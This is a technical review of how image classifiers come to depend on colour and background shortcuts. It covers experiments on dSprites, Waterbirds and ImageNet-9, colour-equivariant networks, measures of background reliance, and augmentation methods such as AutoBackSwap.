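The team trained three kinds of network ten times each: a plain fully connected network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer. Colour determined nearly every answer in all three. The fully connected network and the transformer did not use the other cues, while the ResNet used scale, shape and orientation a little, in decreasing order. When the team removed colour as a cue, scale became the dominant one.

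On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. Scimeca and colleagues interpret this as a preference for skin colour. The evidence is weaker here because ethnicity labels also correlate with other facial features, and because some unlabelled cue probably contributed. None of the three labelled cues fully explained the networks' accuracy on images where all three agreed.

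Their explanation is that many different settings of the weights fit the training images perfectly, some by using colour and others by using shape. If the settings that use colour take up more of the space of possible weights, training is more likely to end in one of them.

Researchers trained ResNets to use a single cue, changed their weights by a random amount, and trained them again on images where all the cues indicated the same label. Networks first trained to use colour returned to it even after large changes to their weights. Those first trained to use shape, scale or orientation increasingly switched to colour as the changes grew. The researchers also traced a path through weight space from a network that used colour to one that used orientation, keeping the training loss near zero throughout. Networks along this path used colour until close to the orientation end.

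Colour solutions may be so common because colour is simple to compute. Scimeca and colleagues estimated each cue's complexity by finding the smallest version of their ResNet that could learn it with less than 1% training error:

| Cue | Weights needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

This is also the order in which the ResNet used them. The link to the weight space comes from an earlier theoretical result about networks with random weights:

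p(f) ≲ 2^(−a × K(f) + b)

Here p(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants, with a positive. Every extra unit of complexity lowers the limit by the same factor, so complex functions must be rare.

The argument has gaps. The formula gives an upper limit for random weights, but training does not draw weights at random. Nobody can compute K exactly, and the number of weights is only a rough substitute. The measured regions of weight space also ranked the cues as colour, shape, scale and orientation, but classifiers used scale more than shape, which is a noticeable exception among only four cues.

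### Other explanations

Networks can favour simple cues over more abstract ones even in images without colour. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (Wolnitza and Dellen, 2019) used small black-and-white images containing two cues, each of which predicted the class perfectly. One was a scatter of 27 pixels, which fell evenly across the image, near its centre or near its corners, depending on the class. The other was a combination of three small symbols, also totalling 27 pixels.

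Wolnitza and Dellen trained a small network on images with two cues, the scatter and the symbols. It then scored 96% on images with only the scatter and 33%, which is chance, on images with only the symbols. The network could learn the symbols perfectly when they were the only cue, but it needed about 849 passes through the data, compared with 95 for the scatter. When the scatter was misleading in 23% of training images, accuracy on the symbols alone rose to 85%.

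The slow learning of the symbols fits the complexity explanation. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) proposes instead that networks first learn whatever accounts for most of the variation in the raw pixels, which is often colour or background. Its example uses two groups of handwritten digits, with 90% of one group coloured red and 90% of the other green. The difference between the average red and average green images accounts for more of the pixel variation than the difference between the two groups of digits.

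Wolnitza and Dellen's result also fits this explanation. The scatter changes the average image of each class, while symbols in random positions barely change it. In dSprites, colour changes the average image much more than orientation does. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would need a cue that is simple to compute but changes very few pixels, such as a coloured dot in one corner. The difference matters for rendered rooms because floors and walls cover much of the picture, and their area alone would give them an advantage.

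*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, meaning how readily a network uses it. In artificial datasets that varied the two independently, networks could rely too much on the more available feature even when it predicted less well. The paper concludes that this tendency is a basic property of deep nonlinear networks. The two vision transformers that kept using wall colour fit this pattern.

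However, the strength of this tendency depends on the network. *Neural Redshift* (2024) trained small networks on digits shown beside a band of colour, where either could predict the target value. Small initial weights made the colour easier to learn, while medium-sized ones made the digit easier. The type of nonlinear function in the network also mattered. The preference for simple cues therefore depends partly on design choices, and the agreement among Scimeca and colleagues' three networks doesn't show that every network would behave the same way.

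The reliability of the cue also has a large effect. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, studied texture, which is a useful comparison even though it isn't colour. They laid a faint texture over photographs from ten classes and varied how often the texture matched the class. In one test, they left existing image features unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top. They then tested it on photographs whose texture belonged to the wrong class:

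| Texture matches the class in training | Accuracy with the wrong texture | Answers that follow the texture |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

The figures are averages over seven kinds of features, including those of convolutional networks and vision transformers. Most of the accuracy loss occurred between 75% and 100% agreement, so a modest share of examples that broke the correlation preserved much of the accuracy. Lowering the quality of the training images did not have the same benefit. When the texture always matched the class but the images were degraded, accuracy with the wrong texture was only 5.6%.

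Park and colleagues also trained whole networks, first on images where texture was unrelated to class and then on images where it predicted the class. Accuracy on images with the wrong texture was 30.5% after the first stage, 4.7% after one pass through the second set of images, and zero after 48 passes. Training first without the shortcut gave no lasting protection against learning it later.

### Colours that were absent from training

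A network can also fail on new colours when colour never predicted the label. Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024), in *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, tested this with Hue-shift 3D Shapes. They divided the dataset's ten hues into two halves. In the 48,000 training images, the floor, wall and object took random colours from the first half only. One test set used the same colours, another used new colours for everything, and a third used new colours only for the object. The table gives the average error over three runs:

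| Network | Seen colours | All colours new | Only object colour new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolutional network | 0% | 51.25% | 26.66% |
| Hue-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CEConv-4 | 0% | 0.60% | 0.53% |

The ordinary network misclassified about half the images when every colour was new, although it made no errors on the colours it had seen. Replacing one familiar floor colour with another could therefore hardly ever have changed its answer, and a test limited to the training colours would have suggested that it was robust. Training did not encourage the network to use colour, but it also included no examples of the missing hues.

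The results suggest that an unfamiliar object colour alone is enough to cause errors, and that unfamiliar floors and walls add to them. The effect of floors and walls is uncertain because the runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19.6 points when only the object colour was new. There was also no test in which only the floor and wall were new, which would isolate their effect.

Hue-4 and CEConv-4 are colour-equivariant networks. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel. Hue-4 makes four copies of each image, with the hue turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and applies the same filters to each. If the hue of the original image turns by 90 degrees, the four copies change order, and the network's internal results change order in the same way. This property is called equivariance. The last step combines the four sets of results without regard to their order, so the final answer is invariant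 to these turns.

Part of Hue-4's perfect score follows almost directly from this design. The ten hues are evenly spaced, so a half-turn of the colour wheel moves the first five exactly onto the last five. Hue-4 includes that half-turn, which makes a room in entirely new colours nearly equivalent to one from the training set. The test with a new object colour is harder, because no single turn of the wheel changes the object's colour without changing the room's. Hue-4 still made no errors on that test, perhaps because its turned copies had exposed the filters to every hue during training.

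CEConv, an earlier design, rotates the hue of the network's filters instead of the hue of the image. Some of the rotated filters contain values outside the valid colour range, and correcting them makes the equivariance only approximate. Using three equal rotations avoids this problem, and the three-rotation version had error rates of only 0.02% and 0.05% on the two sets with new colours.

The benefit is less consistent on ordinary photographs. Compared with a standard ResNet, Hue-4 reduced the error from 25.4% to 20.4% on car models and from 31.5% to 27.4% on pet breeds. But it increased the error on two general collections, from 32.0% to 34.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 18.6% to 20.7% on STL-10. A likely reason is that the same car model comes in many colours, while colour helps identify many of the classes in a general collection.

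Yang and colleagues also built a version for saturation, the intensity of a colour, which can differ between hospitals because they prepare and scan tissue differently. After training on slides from three hospitals, a ResNet-50 had an error of 28.9% on slides from another hospital, compared with 16.1% for the saturation version. All these networks need more computation to run than ordinary networks with the same number of weights, because they process the extra copies.

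### Natural objects in the wrong colours

Researchers had tested networks on blue strawberries and similar images before most of this work. Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, trained networks on photographs in their original colours, then tested them on greyscale versions and on versions with the red, green and blue channels swapped. Swapping makes a red strawberry blue but leaves white, grey and black areas unchanged. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch:

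| Dataset | Original colours | Greyscale | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (10 broad classes) | 70.3% | 64.1% | 52.5% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds) | 68.6% | 47.8% | 31.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 59.1% | 29.9% | 22.9% |
| CUB-200 (200 bird species) | 61.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Oxford-Flowers (102 kinds) | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% |

On the pet breeds, accuracy fell by 20.8 points on greyscale images and by another 16 points on swapped images, which have the wrong colours. On flowers, greyscale alone caused nearly all the loss. Four convolutional architectures gave similar patterns, so the dataset mattered more than the choice of network.

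These losses are harder to judge than errors caused by a painted floor. Floor colour is irrelevant to whether an object is a cube, but yellow petals are good evidence that a flower is a buttercup, so a network that ignored colour would be at a disadvantage with real flowers. Still, 9.7% accuracy is very low when the flower's shape and markings are intact. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet reached 56.3% on the swapped flowers, against 97.4% on the originals. Much of the dependence on colour therefore came from training only on a small collection.

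Swapping channels also recolours the background, so the results don't isolate the effect of the object's colour. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) isolates it in a small example, using trees recoloured by hand and a ResNet-50. Turning three autumn-coloured maples green changed the predicted class from maple to oak for two and to willow for the third. Recolouring five oaks changed the prediction from oak to maple for two and raised the probability of maple for the other three. Ten images can only illustrate the problem. *ColorBench* (2025), a test for models that answer questions about images, applies the same idea to 493 images. It recolours the relevant object, the largest irrelevant region or the whole picture in separate versions of each image, so one can trace a changed answer to a particular region.

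Standard networks trained on ImageNet still depend on colour. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, found that a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.4% in greyscale and dropped sharply at some hue rotations. They trained a second network partly to match the outputs of a model that had learned from an event camera, which records changes in brightness but not colour. This network scored 69.7% in colour, 4.2 points lower than the first, and 64.6% in greyscale, 2.2 points higher. That is a poor trade-off unless colours are unreliable. The second network's accuracy also stayed nearly constant across hue rotations.

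The available evidence on larger general-purpose models concerns a different question, how they name an object's colour. In *When to Call an Apple Red*, Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B what colour the objects in line drawings were. They filled between 0% and 100% of each object with its usual colour or with a wrong one, such as blue for a strawberry.

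When more than 55% of the object was filled with colour, the models and people almost always named the colour in the drawing, even when it was wrong for the object. The models did worse when there was little or no colour. On completely white drawings of familiar objects, every model except Claude Opus 4.6 gave the object's usual colour in 15–25% of cases, while people never did. With 20% of the object in its usual colour, all five models named that colour for most objects, but people answered "white" about 70% of the time.

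The models made no such mistakes on white shapes with no usual colour, so the errors came from recognising the object. This is the reverse of the flower problem, where colour determined what the network recognised. The tests don't show how often these models would misidentify a blue strawberry, because every question already named the object.

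## How classifiers respond to changes of background in photographs

The background of a photograph often carries information about the object in it, unlike the floor colour in 3D Shapes. Fish tend to appear in water and insects on leaves, so objects are correlated with scenes in almost any large collection of photographs. Networks can learn these correlations, and researchers have measured how much the background helps a network classify objects and how often the network fails when the background doesn't match the object.

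### Accuracy without the object

In 2020, Xiao and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet-9 pictures from which they had removed the object. In one version they blacked out the rectangular box around the object, in another they filled the box with copies of the surrounding background, and in a third they blacked out only the area inside the object's outline. The networks then picked the correct class out of nine about 40–50% of the time, both on new pictures without objects and on complete photographs, compared with 11% for guessing. A blacked-out outline reveals the object's shape, but accuracy was in the same range with the filled box, which does not show the shape.

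Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, ran a harder test on 32 ready-made networks that had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes from complete photographs. They covered the object in each of 31,801 photographs with a white patch. Random guessing would get 0.1% right. ResNet-18 got 74.3% of the unmodified photographs right and 0.89% of the covered ones. A much larger network, a ResNeXt-101, got 87.4% and 5.88%. Networks whose accuracy on the unmodified photographs was between these two mostly ranked in the same order on the covered ones.

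This result may mean that stronger networks rely more on backgrounds, or that they are better at recognising whatever the patches left uncovered of the objects. The patches followed boxes drawn by ImageNet's annotators, who had sometimes missed part of the object or marked only some of the ants in a picture. Sehwag and colleagues knew about these errors and compared every network with ResNet-18 to cancel them out, but that works only if all the networks are equally good at using the uncovered parts.

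### The background gap as networks improved

The background gap compares same-class with random-class backgrounds to measure how much backgrounds mislead a network, which is different from how well the network can use them. Xiao and colleagues measured both for ten networks. Five had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the other five had trained directly on the nine broad classes, using a larger set of ImageNet photographs. Within each group, the networks are ordered from least to most accurate on that group's main test.

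| Training classes | Original photographs | Background alone | Background gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 91.0% | 15.7% | 13.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.6% | 11.9% | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 96.2% | 17.8% | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 95.8% | 20.7% | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 96.8% | 20.6% | 7.8 |
| 9 | 86.7% | 41.5% | 22.0 |
| 9 | 95.7% | 43.6% | 17.3 |
| 9 | 96.3% | 43.6% | 14.3 |
| 9 | 97.2% | 45.1% | 12.6 |
| 9 | 97.6% | 45.7% | 13.0 |

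Within each group, the better networks tended to classify more images correctly from the background alone, but to lose less accuracy when the background's class changed. These trends are compatible because a network that recognises the object more reliably relies less on the background, even if it has also become better at using it. However, there are only ten networks, and the gap doesn't shrink steadily. Among the five trained on 1,000 classes, the third has the smallest gap.

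The training classes mattered as much as the architecture. ResNet-50 had a gap of 6.0 points after training on 1,000 classes and 14.3 points after training on nine. Xiao and colleagues looked at whether the finer classes or the larger number of images explained the difference, found no support for either explanation, and left the question open.

However, the two versions of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate on random backgrounds, at 76.3% and 75.6%. Nearly all the difference in their gaps comes from same-class backgrounds, where the nine-class version scored 89.9% and the other 82.3%. In a wider variant of the network, the nine-class version again had the larger gap, 12.6 points against 8.7, but was also more accurate on random backgrounds, at 78.0% against 73.0%. A network can therefore have a large background gap because it gains a lot from suitable backgrounds, without doing worse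 than other networks on unsuitable ones.

Sehwag and colleagues replaced backgrounds with plain white or a texture. On ImageNet, accuracy fell substantially for all 32 networks, but less for the more accurate ones, matching the trend in the table. On VOC12, a smaller collection, accuracy was 95% on the original photographs, 75% on white and 46% on textures. On Caltech101, it was 94%, 85% and 74% respectively.

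Neither a white nor a textured background contains the original scene, so the missing scene can't explain why textures lowered accuracy so much more than white did. Clutter probably explains some of the difference, as it did for the rendered mugs of Leclerc and colleagues. Part of the drop in accuracy may also come from how odd the pictures look, as with ImageNet-9's black backgrounds.

Averages also hide a few unusually misleading backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues took backgrounds from insect photographs, pasted objects from the other eight classes onto them, and tested a ResNet-50 trained on all nine classes. The most effective background caused the network to classify 52% of the objects as insects. For 66.55% of the objects, at least one insect background caused this error. Most insect backgrounds rarely did, so a test with one random background per object will usually miss the worst cases.

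### An audit of 72 networks

The 2020 results come from networks that are now old and describe whole test sets rather than individual pictures. In 2026, you returned to ImageNet-9 with 72 networks to test whether DECAF's measures, computed along a reveal path, predict how a network behaves on a particular picture.

Twenty-four of the networks were ready-made ImageNet classifiers, from ResNets to several kinds of vision transformer. Their probabilities for the 1,000 ImageNet classes were summed within each of the nine broad classes. The other 48 came from fine-tuning six architectures twice on each of four versions of the training images: the originals, random backgrounds, backgrounds that always came from the next class in the list, and objects on black. These versions were meant to produce networks that depend on the background to different degrees and in different ways. The tests on individual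 pictures used 768 objects and 32 of the 72 networks, which gives 24,576 combinations.

In the first test, a combination counted as reliant on the background if the network predicted the correct class with a same-class background, but a random-class background either changed the prediction or lowered the probability of the true class by at least 0.20. A fall from 0.95 to 0.70 counts even though the prediction stays correct.

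The second test covered only pairs whose complete images differed by less than 0.02 in the probability of the true class. Other changes were applied to the background, namely blur, noise, pixelation, a colour shift and shuffled patches, each at two strengths. A pair counted as sensitive if any of these changed the predicted class or moved the probability by at least 0.20.

The table shows how well each measure predicted the two behaviours. The score is the chance that a case with the behaviour ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

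| Measure | Background reliance | Hidden sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.930 | – |
| Fragility | – | 0.878 |
| Total response | 0.900 | 0.433 |
| Final difference only | 0.960 | 0.316 |

Evidence predicted reliance well, but the plain difference between the two complete images predicted it better, which is unsurprising because the definition of reliance uses that difference.

Fragility appears to offer more, but its lead over total response needs explaining. The two measures are equal for pairs with almost no final difference, so they must rank those pairs identically. Their scores can differ this much only if the ranking also included pairs with a clear final difference, which have zero fragility by definition and often a large total response. Some of fragility's success would then come from the 0.02 threshold alone. Ranking pairs from the smallest final difference to the largest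 would score 0.684 (1 − 0.316). Fragility does better than that, but its advantage is smaller than the table suggests.

Another comparison used cases with nearly equal total responses and added a third behaviour, in which a background from the next class makes the network name that class instead of the object's. In 96.4% of cases, the largest of DECAF's three parts matched a behaviour that was present. Total response scored 35.0%, about a third, because a single number does not distinguish between the three behaviours.

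Other comparisons were less one-sided. Among cases with similar total responses, the average prediction score for the three behaviours rose from 0.517 to 0.677, which is useful but far from reliable. Predictors trained on some families of networks and tested on others scored 0.862 with DECAF's measures and 0.867 with a set of simpler statistics, such as the net response and the number of times its direction changed. The reveal path evidently contains information about behaviour, but other summaries of it can work just as well.

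DECAF has a clearer advantage for ranking networks. When networks were ranked by total response, the rankings from a gradual fade and from revealing patches one at a time had a correlation of only 0.17 for random-class backgrounds. When they were ranked by evidence, the correlation was 0.86. An engineer using total response to choose the network least sensitive to background could therefore get a quite different answer after changing the order in which the picture appears.

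### Vision-language models

All the networks discussed so far learned from class labels. Vision-language models learn from images paired with text and can classify pictures without training on the task, which researchers call zero-shot classification. A model used this way has not been trained on the unbalanced Waterbirds training set, so any dependence on the background must come from its earlier training.

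Roder and Schweighofer tested three general models as zero-shot baselines for their training method. CLIP converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers and picks the class name whose numbers are closest to the picture's. SAM 3 outlines any named object, and the class with the largest outlined area is chosen. Qwen3-VL answers questions about pictures, and the researchers instructed it to ignore the background. They tested the models on Waterbirds and Spawrious. Spawrious contains generated pictures of four dog breeds in six kinds of scenery and has six tests of varying difficulty.

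| Model | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, all images | Spawrious, worst group (range over six tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 31.5% | 60.0% | 79.6–92.4% |
| SAM 3 | 38.0% | 64.1% | 51.2–64.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.6% | 86.5% | 72.8–85.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained on the task | 74.9% | 93.6% | 34.5–89.1% |

On Waterbirds, CLIP and SAM 3 did much worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the biased training set. Qwen3-VL came close to the ResNet-50 when given the instruction about the background, but was considerably less accurate without it.

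These figures don't prove that CLIP classifies the scenery instead of the bird. The test set contains 4,510 landbirds and 1,284 waterbirds. A classifier that ignored the background would produce the same two figures if it got 68.1% of landbirds and 31.5% of waterbirds right. Many classifiers that depend heavily on the background would also produce them. Distinguishing between these cases requires the accuracy for each of the four groups or, better, results for the same bird on both backgrounds.

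The class names "waterbird" and "landbird" may also cause errors, because they are unusual words for a caption and each contains the name of a background. A model that matches pictures with words could associate "waterbird" with any picture of water, even if it would correctly name the species. Dog breeds have ordinary names that don't mention scenery, and CLIP's worst-group accuracy on them was higher than that of every trained method in three of the six Spawrious tests. Roder and Schweighofer attribute the good results to the many dogs in the models' training data and to the absence of strong links between breeds and scenes. The Waterbirds scores are therefore weak evidence of how the models would handle familiar classes. Newer models may also do better than Qwen3-VL, which dates from 2025.

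Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *LeVLJEPA*. They trained three image encoders of the same design on the same 92 million image–text pairs, changing only the training objective. Two objectives, InfoNCE (used by CLIP) and SigLIP, pull the representations of matching images and texts together and push mismatched ones apart. The third, LeVLJEPA, trains the model to predict the text's representation from the image's and vice versa, without using mismatched pairs. The researchers then froze the encoders and trained a simple classifier on each, using the original ImageNet-9 photographs.

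| Objective | Original | Same-class background | Random-class background | Background gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 95.98% | 89.41% | 77.31% | 12.10 |
| SigLIP | 96.44% | 89.41% | 78.35% | 11.06 |
| LeVLJEPA | 96.96% | 91.01% | 79.75% | 11.26 |

Kuhn and colleagues conclude that LeVLJEPA is the least sensitive to backgrounds, because its accuracy fell the least from the original photographs to random backgrounds, by 17.21 points. However, that drop includes accuracy lost because of the pasting itself. SigLIP has a slightly smaller background gap, but the difference of 0.20 points is about eight of the 4,050 test images, which is too few to rank one model above the other. LeVLJEPA was the most accurate on every version, but that seems to reflect better recognition overall and more tolerance of pasted edges.

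All three gaps are close to those of the better nine-class networks from 2020. Training on tens of millions of captions did not remove the dependence on backgrounds, at least in encoders of this moderate size.

### Where the background takes hold inside a network

Each layer of an image classifier mixes information from different positions in the image, so information about a lake in the background can reach the part of the network that represents the bird. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, traced this movement in ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, using the Waterbirds and UrbanCars datasets. In UrbanCars, both the scene and a second object beside the car can serve as shortcuts.

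The test compares an original image of a bird with a copy in which the team removed or replaced a cue, such as the background, but kept the bird. They used only pairs in which this change lowered the score of the predicted class by at least 0.5. They ran the network on both images and stored the internal values at every layer. Then they reran the original, but at one chosen layer they replaced the values at the background's positions with those from the edited copy. The remaining layers ran as usual. Repeating this for each layer shows how late in the network the replacement still lowers the score.

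Withdrawability measures how much of the background's effect the replacement removes:

W(l) = [s(original) − s(replaced at layer l)] / [s(original) − s(cue removed)]

Here s is the score for the class that the classifier predicts for the original image. Suppose the score for "waterbird" is 8 with the lake and 5 without it. If a replacement at an early layer lowers the score to 5.3, withdrawability at that layer is (8 − 5.3)/(8 − 5) = 0.9. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 7.7, withdrawability there is 0.1.

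Locality is the share of the total difference in internal values between the two runs that lies at the background's positions. It can fall while withdrawability stays high, because traces of the lake may have reached the bird's positions without yet affecting the answer much.

Locality fell before withdrawability collapsed in 79.6–88.5% of cases, depending on the network and dataset. Wang and Lu call the collapse of withdrawability lock-in, and define it as a withdrawability of at most 0.20 at three successive measuring points. Lock-in occurred in 86.2–93.1% of cases, at a median depth between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. After lock-in, replacing the values at the background's own positions has little effect on the answer.

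In the vision transformer, some late lock-in follows from the design of the test. The network bases its answer on a separate class token, which collects information from all positions and is not replaced in the test. After the last block, changing the image positions can't alter the answer, so withdrawability must be zero there.

ResNet-50 gives stronger evidence because it averages all positions after the last block and computes the scores directly from that average. Withdrawability after that block is therefore exactly the share of the background's net effect that still comes from the background's positions. If it remains at most 0.20, at least 80% of the effect comes from the bird's positions.

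Wang and Lu used these findings to build a correction called Evidence Reset, which adds two small networks and leaves the classifier unchanged. The first network takes the image and an outline of the cue, and selects a layer where the cue's influence has begun to spread but can still be removed. The second uses the surrounding values to estimate what the values at the cue's positions would be without the cue, and fills in those estimates. The table gives averages over the two architectures. Group DRO, the comparison method of Sagawa and colleagues, trains the classifier to minimise its loss on the group where that loss is highest.

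| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | UrbanCars, average | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.8% | 75.8% | 94.7% | 47.7% |
| Group DRO | 95.0% | 91.0% | 92.8% | 68.9% |
| Cue removed from the input image | 94.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 63.8% |
| Reset at one fixed layer | 96.0% | 91.4% | 94.3% | 73.9% |
| Evidence Reset | 96.3% | 93.8% | 94.6% | 77.3% |

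Resetting the cue at a random layer gave about three-quarters of the improvement, and choosing the layer for each image gave the rest. Averaged over both datasets, worst-group accuracy was about 61.8% with ordinary training, 79.7% with a reset at a random layer and 85.6% with the full method.

The comparison with Group DRO is also uneven, because Evidence Reset receives an outline of the cue with every test image. Waterbirds and UrbanCars supply these outlines, but ordinary photographs don't come with them, and drawing one requires knowing which part of the photograph is misleading. The method is more useful as evidence that the timing of a correction matters. The best correction before lock-in gave a worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than the best one after it.

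### When the background is useful context

The background can help identify an object, although most of these experiments treat dependence on it as a defect. People use context too. A blurred shape on a lake is more likely to be a duck than a pheasant, so a classifier that ignored the lake would lose useful information.

Using the background to classify a bird is reasonable as long as each kind of bird still tends to appear in its usual place. Suppose both kinds of bird are equally common and the visible parts of a bird favour "waterbird" by 4 to 1. The background is land, and 95% of each kind of bird appears in its usual place, so the background favours "landbird" by 19 to 1. If the two clues are independent given the kind of bird, the odds of a waterbird are 4 to 19, a probability of 17%, so "landbird" is the best answer. If birds and backgrounds are unrelated at test time, that answer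 is wrong 80% of the time, even though the classifier learned its training data correctly.

To estimate how often networks need the background in ordinary photographs, Xiao and colleagues compared each network's answers on the original picture, on the object with a random background, and on the background alone. In about 35% of pictures, the network seemed to need the background, since it was right on the original but wrong when the background was random. The original background rarely caused a mistake, so on photographs like those in the training set, backgrounds helped much more often than they hurt.

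The 35% is probably too high, because pasting also causes errors. The ResNet-50 trained on nine classes lost 20.7 points of accuracy when the original backgrounds were replaced with random ones, but it lost 6.4 points even when the new backgrounds came from the right class. The remaining 14.3 points are still enough to support the objection.

Context can also explain some of what DECAF records as fragility. Early on the main reveal path, the object is blurred, so a sensible observer would rely more on the scene than they would once the object is clear. A response to the background that appears in the blurred stages and then vanishes is therefore consistent with good use of context. The results of You's separate test of hidden sensitivity are harder to explain this way, because that test altered the background while the object stayed visible.

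The objection is weakest when a network names the background's class even though the object is easy to see. If a dog is clearly visible on a leaf, the usefulness of context doesn't justify the answer "insect", even though dogs rarely sit on leaves. A fair test would need people to judge how recognisable each pasted object is without its scene. Errors on clearly recognisable objects would then count as faults, while errors on doubtful ones could result from using context that usually helps.

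## Training on images with changed colours and backgrounds

The most direct way to stop a classifier from using an irrelevant attribute is to change that attribute at random in the training images, keep the labels, and train with the ordinary loss. This is a form of data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of images to a training set.

Suppose two shapes are equally common, and floor colour agrees with shape in 95% of the training images. A network that uses only the floor can reduce its average loss to 0.199. If every floor is recoloured without regard to shape, the colour agrees with the shape only half the time. A floor-only network can then do no better than guess, giving each shape a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.693.

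The same reasoning holds for any attribute. If a program picks the background without regard to the object or its label, then

p(label | object, background) = p(label | object)

A network minimises its average loss by giving each class its true probability. These probabilities no longer depend on the background, so a network with the lowest possible loss ignores it. The ordinary loss therefore favours invariance without an added penalty.

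However, training on changed images does little to remove small remaining sensitivities, because removing them barely lowers the loss. If changing the floor moves the probability of the correct shape between 0.99 and 0.97, using the average of the two logits on both floors would lower the average loss by only about 0.003. This is one reason to penalise the difference between the outputs directly.

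### How AutoBackSwap makes its training images

Changing the floor colour in a 3D Shapes image only requires looking up the matching image in the dataset, but changing the background of a photograph requires separating it from the object. In June 2026, Roder and Schweighofer presented Automated Background Swapping (AutoBackSwap), which does this with little manual work.

For Waterbirds, an annotator divided 287 training images into 16 × 16 grids and marked the patches that contained part of the bird. This took a little over four hours. The researchers then trained a small network, the detector, to predict these marks, and ran it on the whole training set.

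The detector estimates how likely each patch is to contain the bird, and two thresholds turn these estimates into two masks. The mask for cutting out the bird includes only patches with high estimates, so that little of the old scene comes with it. The mask for the background removes every patch that might contain the bird, because a leftover wing could cause the next network to redraw the bird. That network is a ready-made image generator called AOT-GAN, which fills the hole in a step known as inpainting.

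The training program then picks a bird at random, rotates, shifts and resizes it, and pastes it onto a randomly chosen background. The 4,795 training images provide about 23 million combinations of bird and background. The classifier trains on these composites with the ordinary loss. It classifies test images unmodified, so it doesn't need the detector or the generator after training.

AutoBackSwap picks waterbirds or landbirds with equal probability and takes the background from an image of that class. About half the chosen backgrounds show water, because 95% of the birds in each class appear against their usual background. Picking uniformly from all the backgrounds would give water only 26% of the time, since landbirds are much more common. Ideally, the program would choose water or land backgrounds directly with equal probability, but this requires a background label for every image.

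The choice made little difference. Worst-group accuracy was 93.8% with background labels, 93.0% with the class-based rule and 93.1% with uniform sampling. This fits the reasoning above, because the program always chooses the background independently of the bird it pastes. Breaking the correlation does not require equal numbers of water and land backgrounds.

### Comparison on Waterbirds

Roder and Schweighofer compared AutoBackSwap with ordinary training and six other methods:

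- Heavy augmentation distorts colours, blends pairs of training images and pastes parts of one image into another.
- DFR retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of images from each group.
- AFR also retrains the last layer, but weights images according to the network's earlier errors.
- Group DRO concentrates on the group with the highest loss.
- CORAL aligns the statistics of the network's internal features across backgrounds.
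- A 2021 method by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg uses an outline of every bird. It trains the network to recognise the bird in artificial surroundings, and to lower the probability of its class when the bird is missing.

The team trained each method twice, once on the full training set and once without the 240 examples that break the correlation. The table shows averages over five runs of ResNet-50, and the "all images" columns show plain accuracy.

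| Method | Full set: worst group | Full set: all images | Without the 240: worst group | Without the 240: all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 93.6% | 33.4% | 68.4% |
| Heavy augmentation | 74.3% | 87.4% | 15.9% | 61.5% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 94.3% | 15.1% | 60.1% |
| AFR | 78.6% | 88.5% | 22.2% | 64.2% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 94.8% | 27.6% | 65.3% |
| CORAL | 78.4% | 93.6% | 22.0% | 65.0% |
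| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7% | 95.7% | 79.1% | 91.4% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 95.1% |

Without the 240 images of birds on mismatched backgrounds, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6% for Group DRO and from 78.4% to 22.0% for CORAL, but by only 0.8 points for AutoBackSwap. The remaining images show only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. Group DRO can still give more weight to one of these groups, but neither contains a bird on a mismatched background. The problem is worse for CORAL, because each background now appears with only one kind of bird, so making the features for water and land more alike also makes the two kinds of bird harder to tell apart.

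AutoBackSwap and Chang and colleagues' method both create the missing combinations of bird and background, which requires the birds' locations in the images. AutoBackSwap uses 287 coarse masks, whereas Chang and colleagues' method used a pixel-level outline of every training bird. Group DRO, CORAL and DFR used background labels instead. The comparison is therefore between methods given different information, and the best choice partly depends on which labels are easiest to collect.

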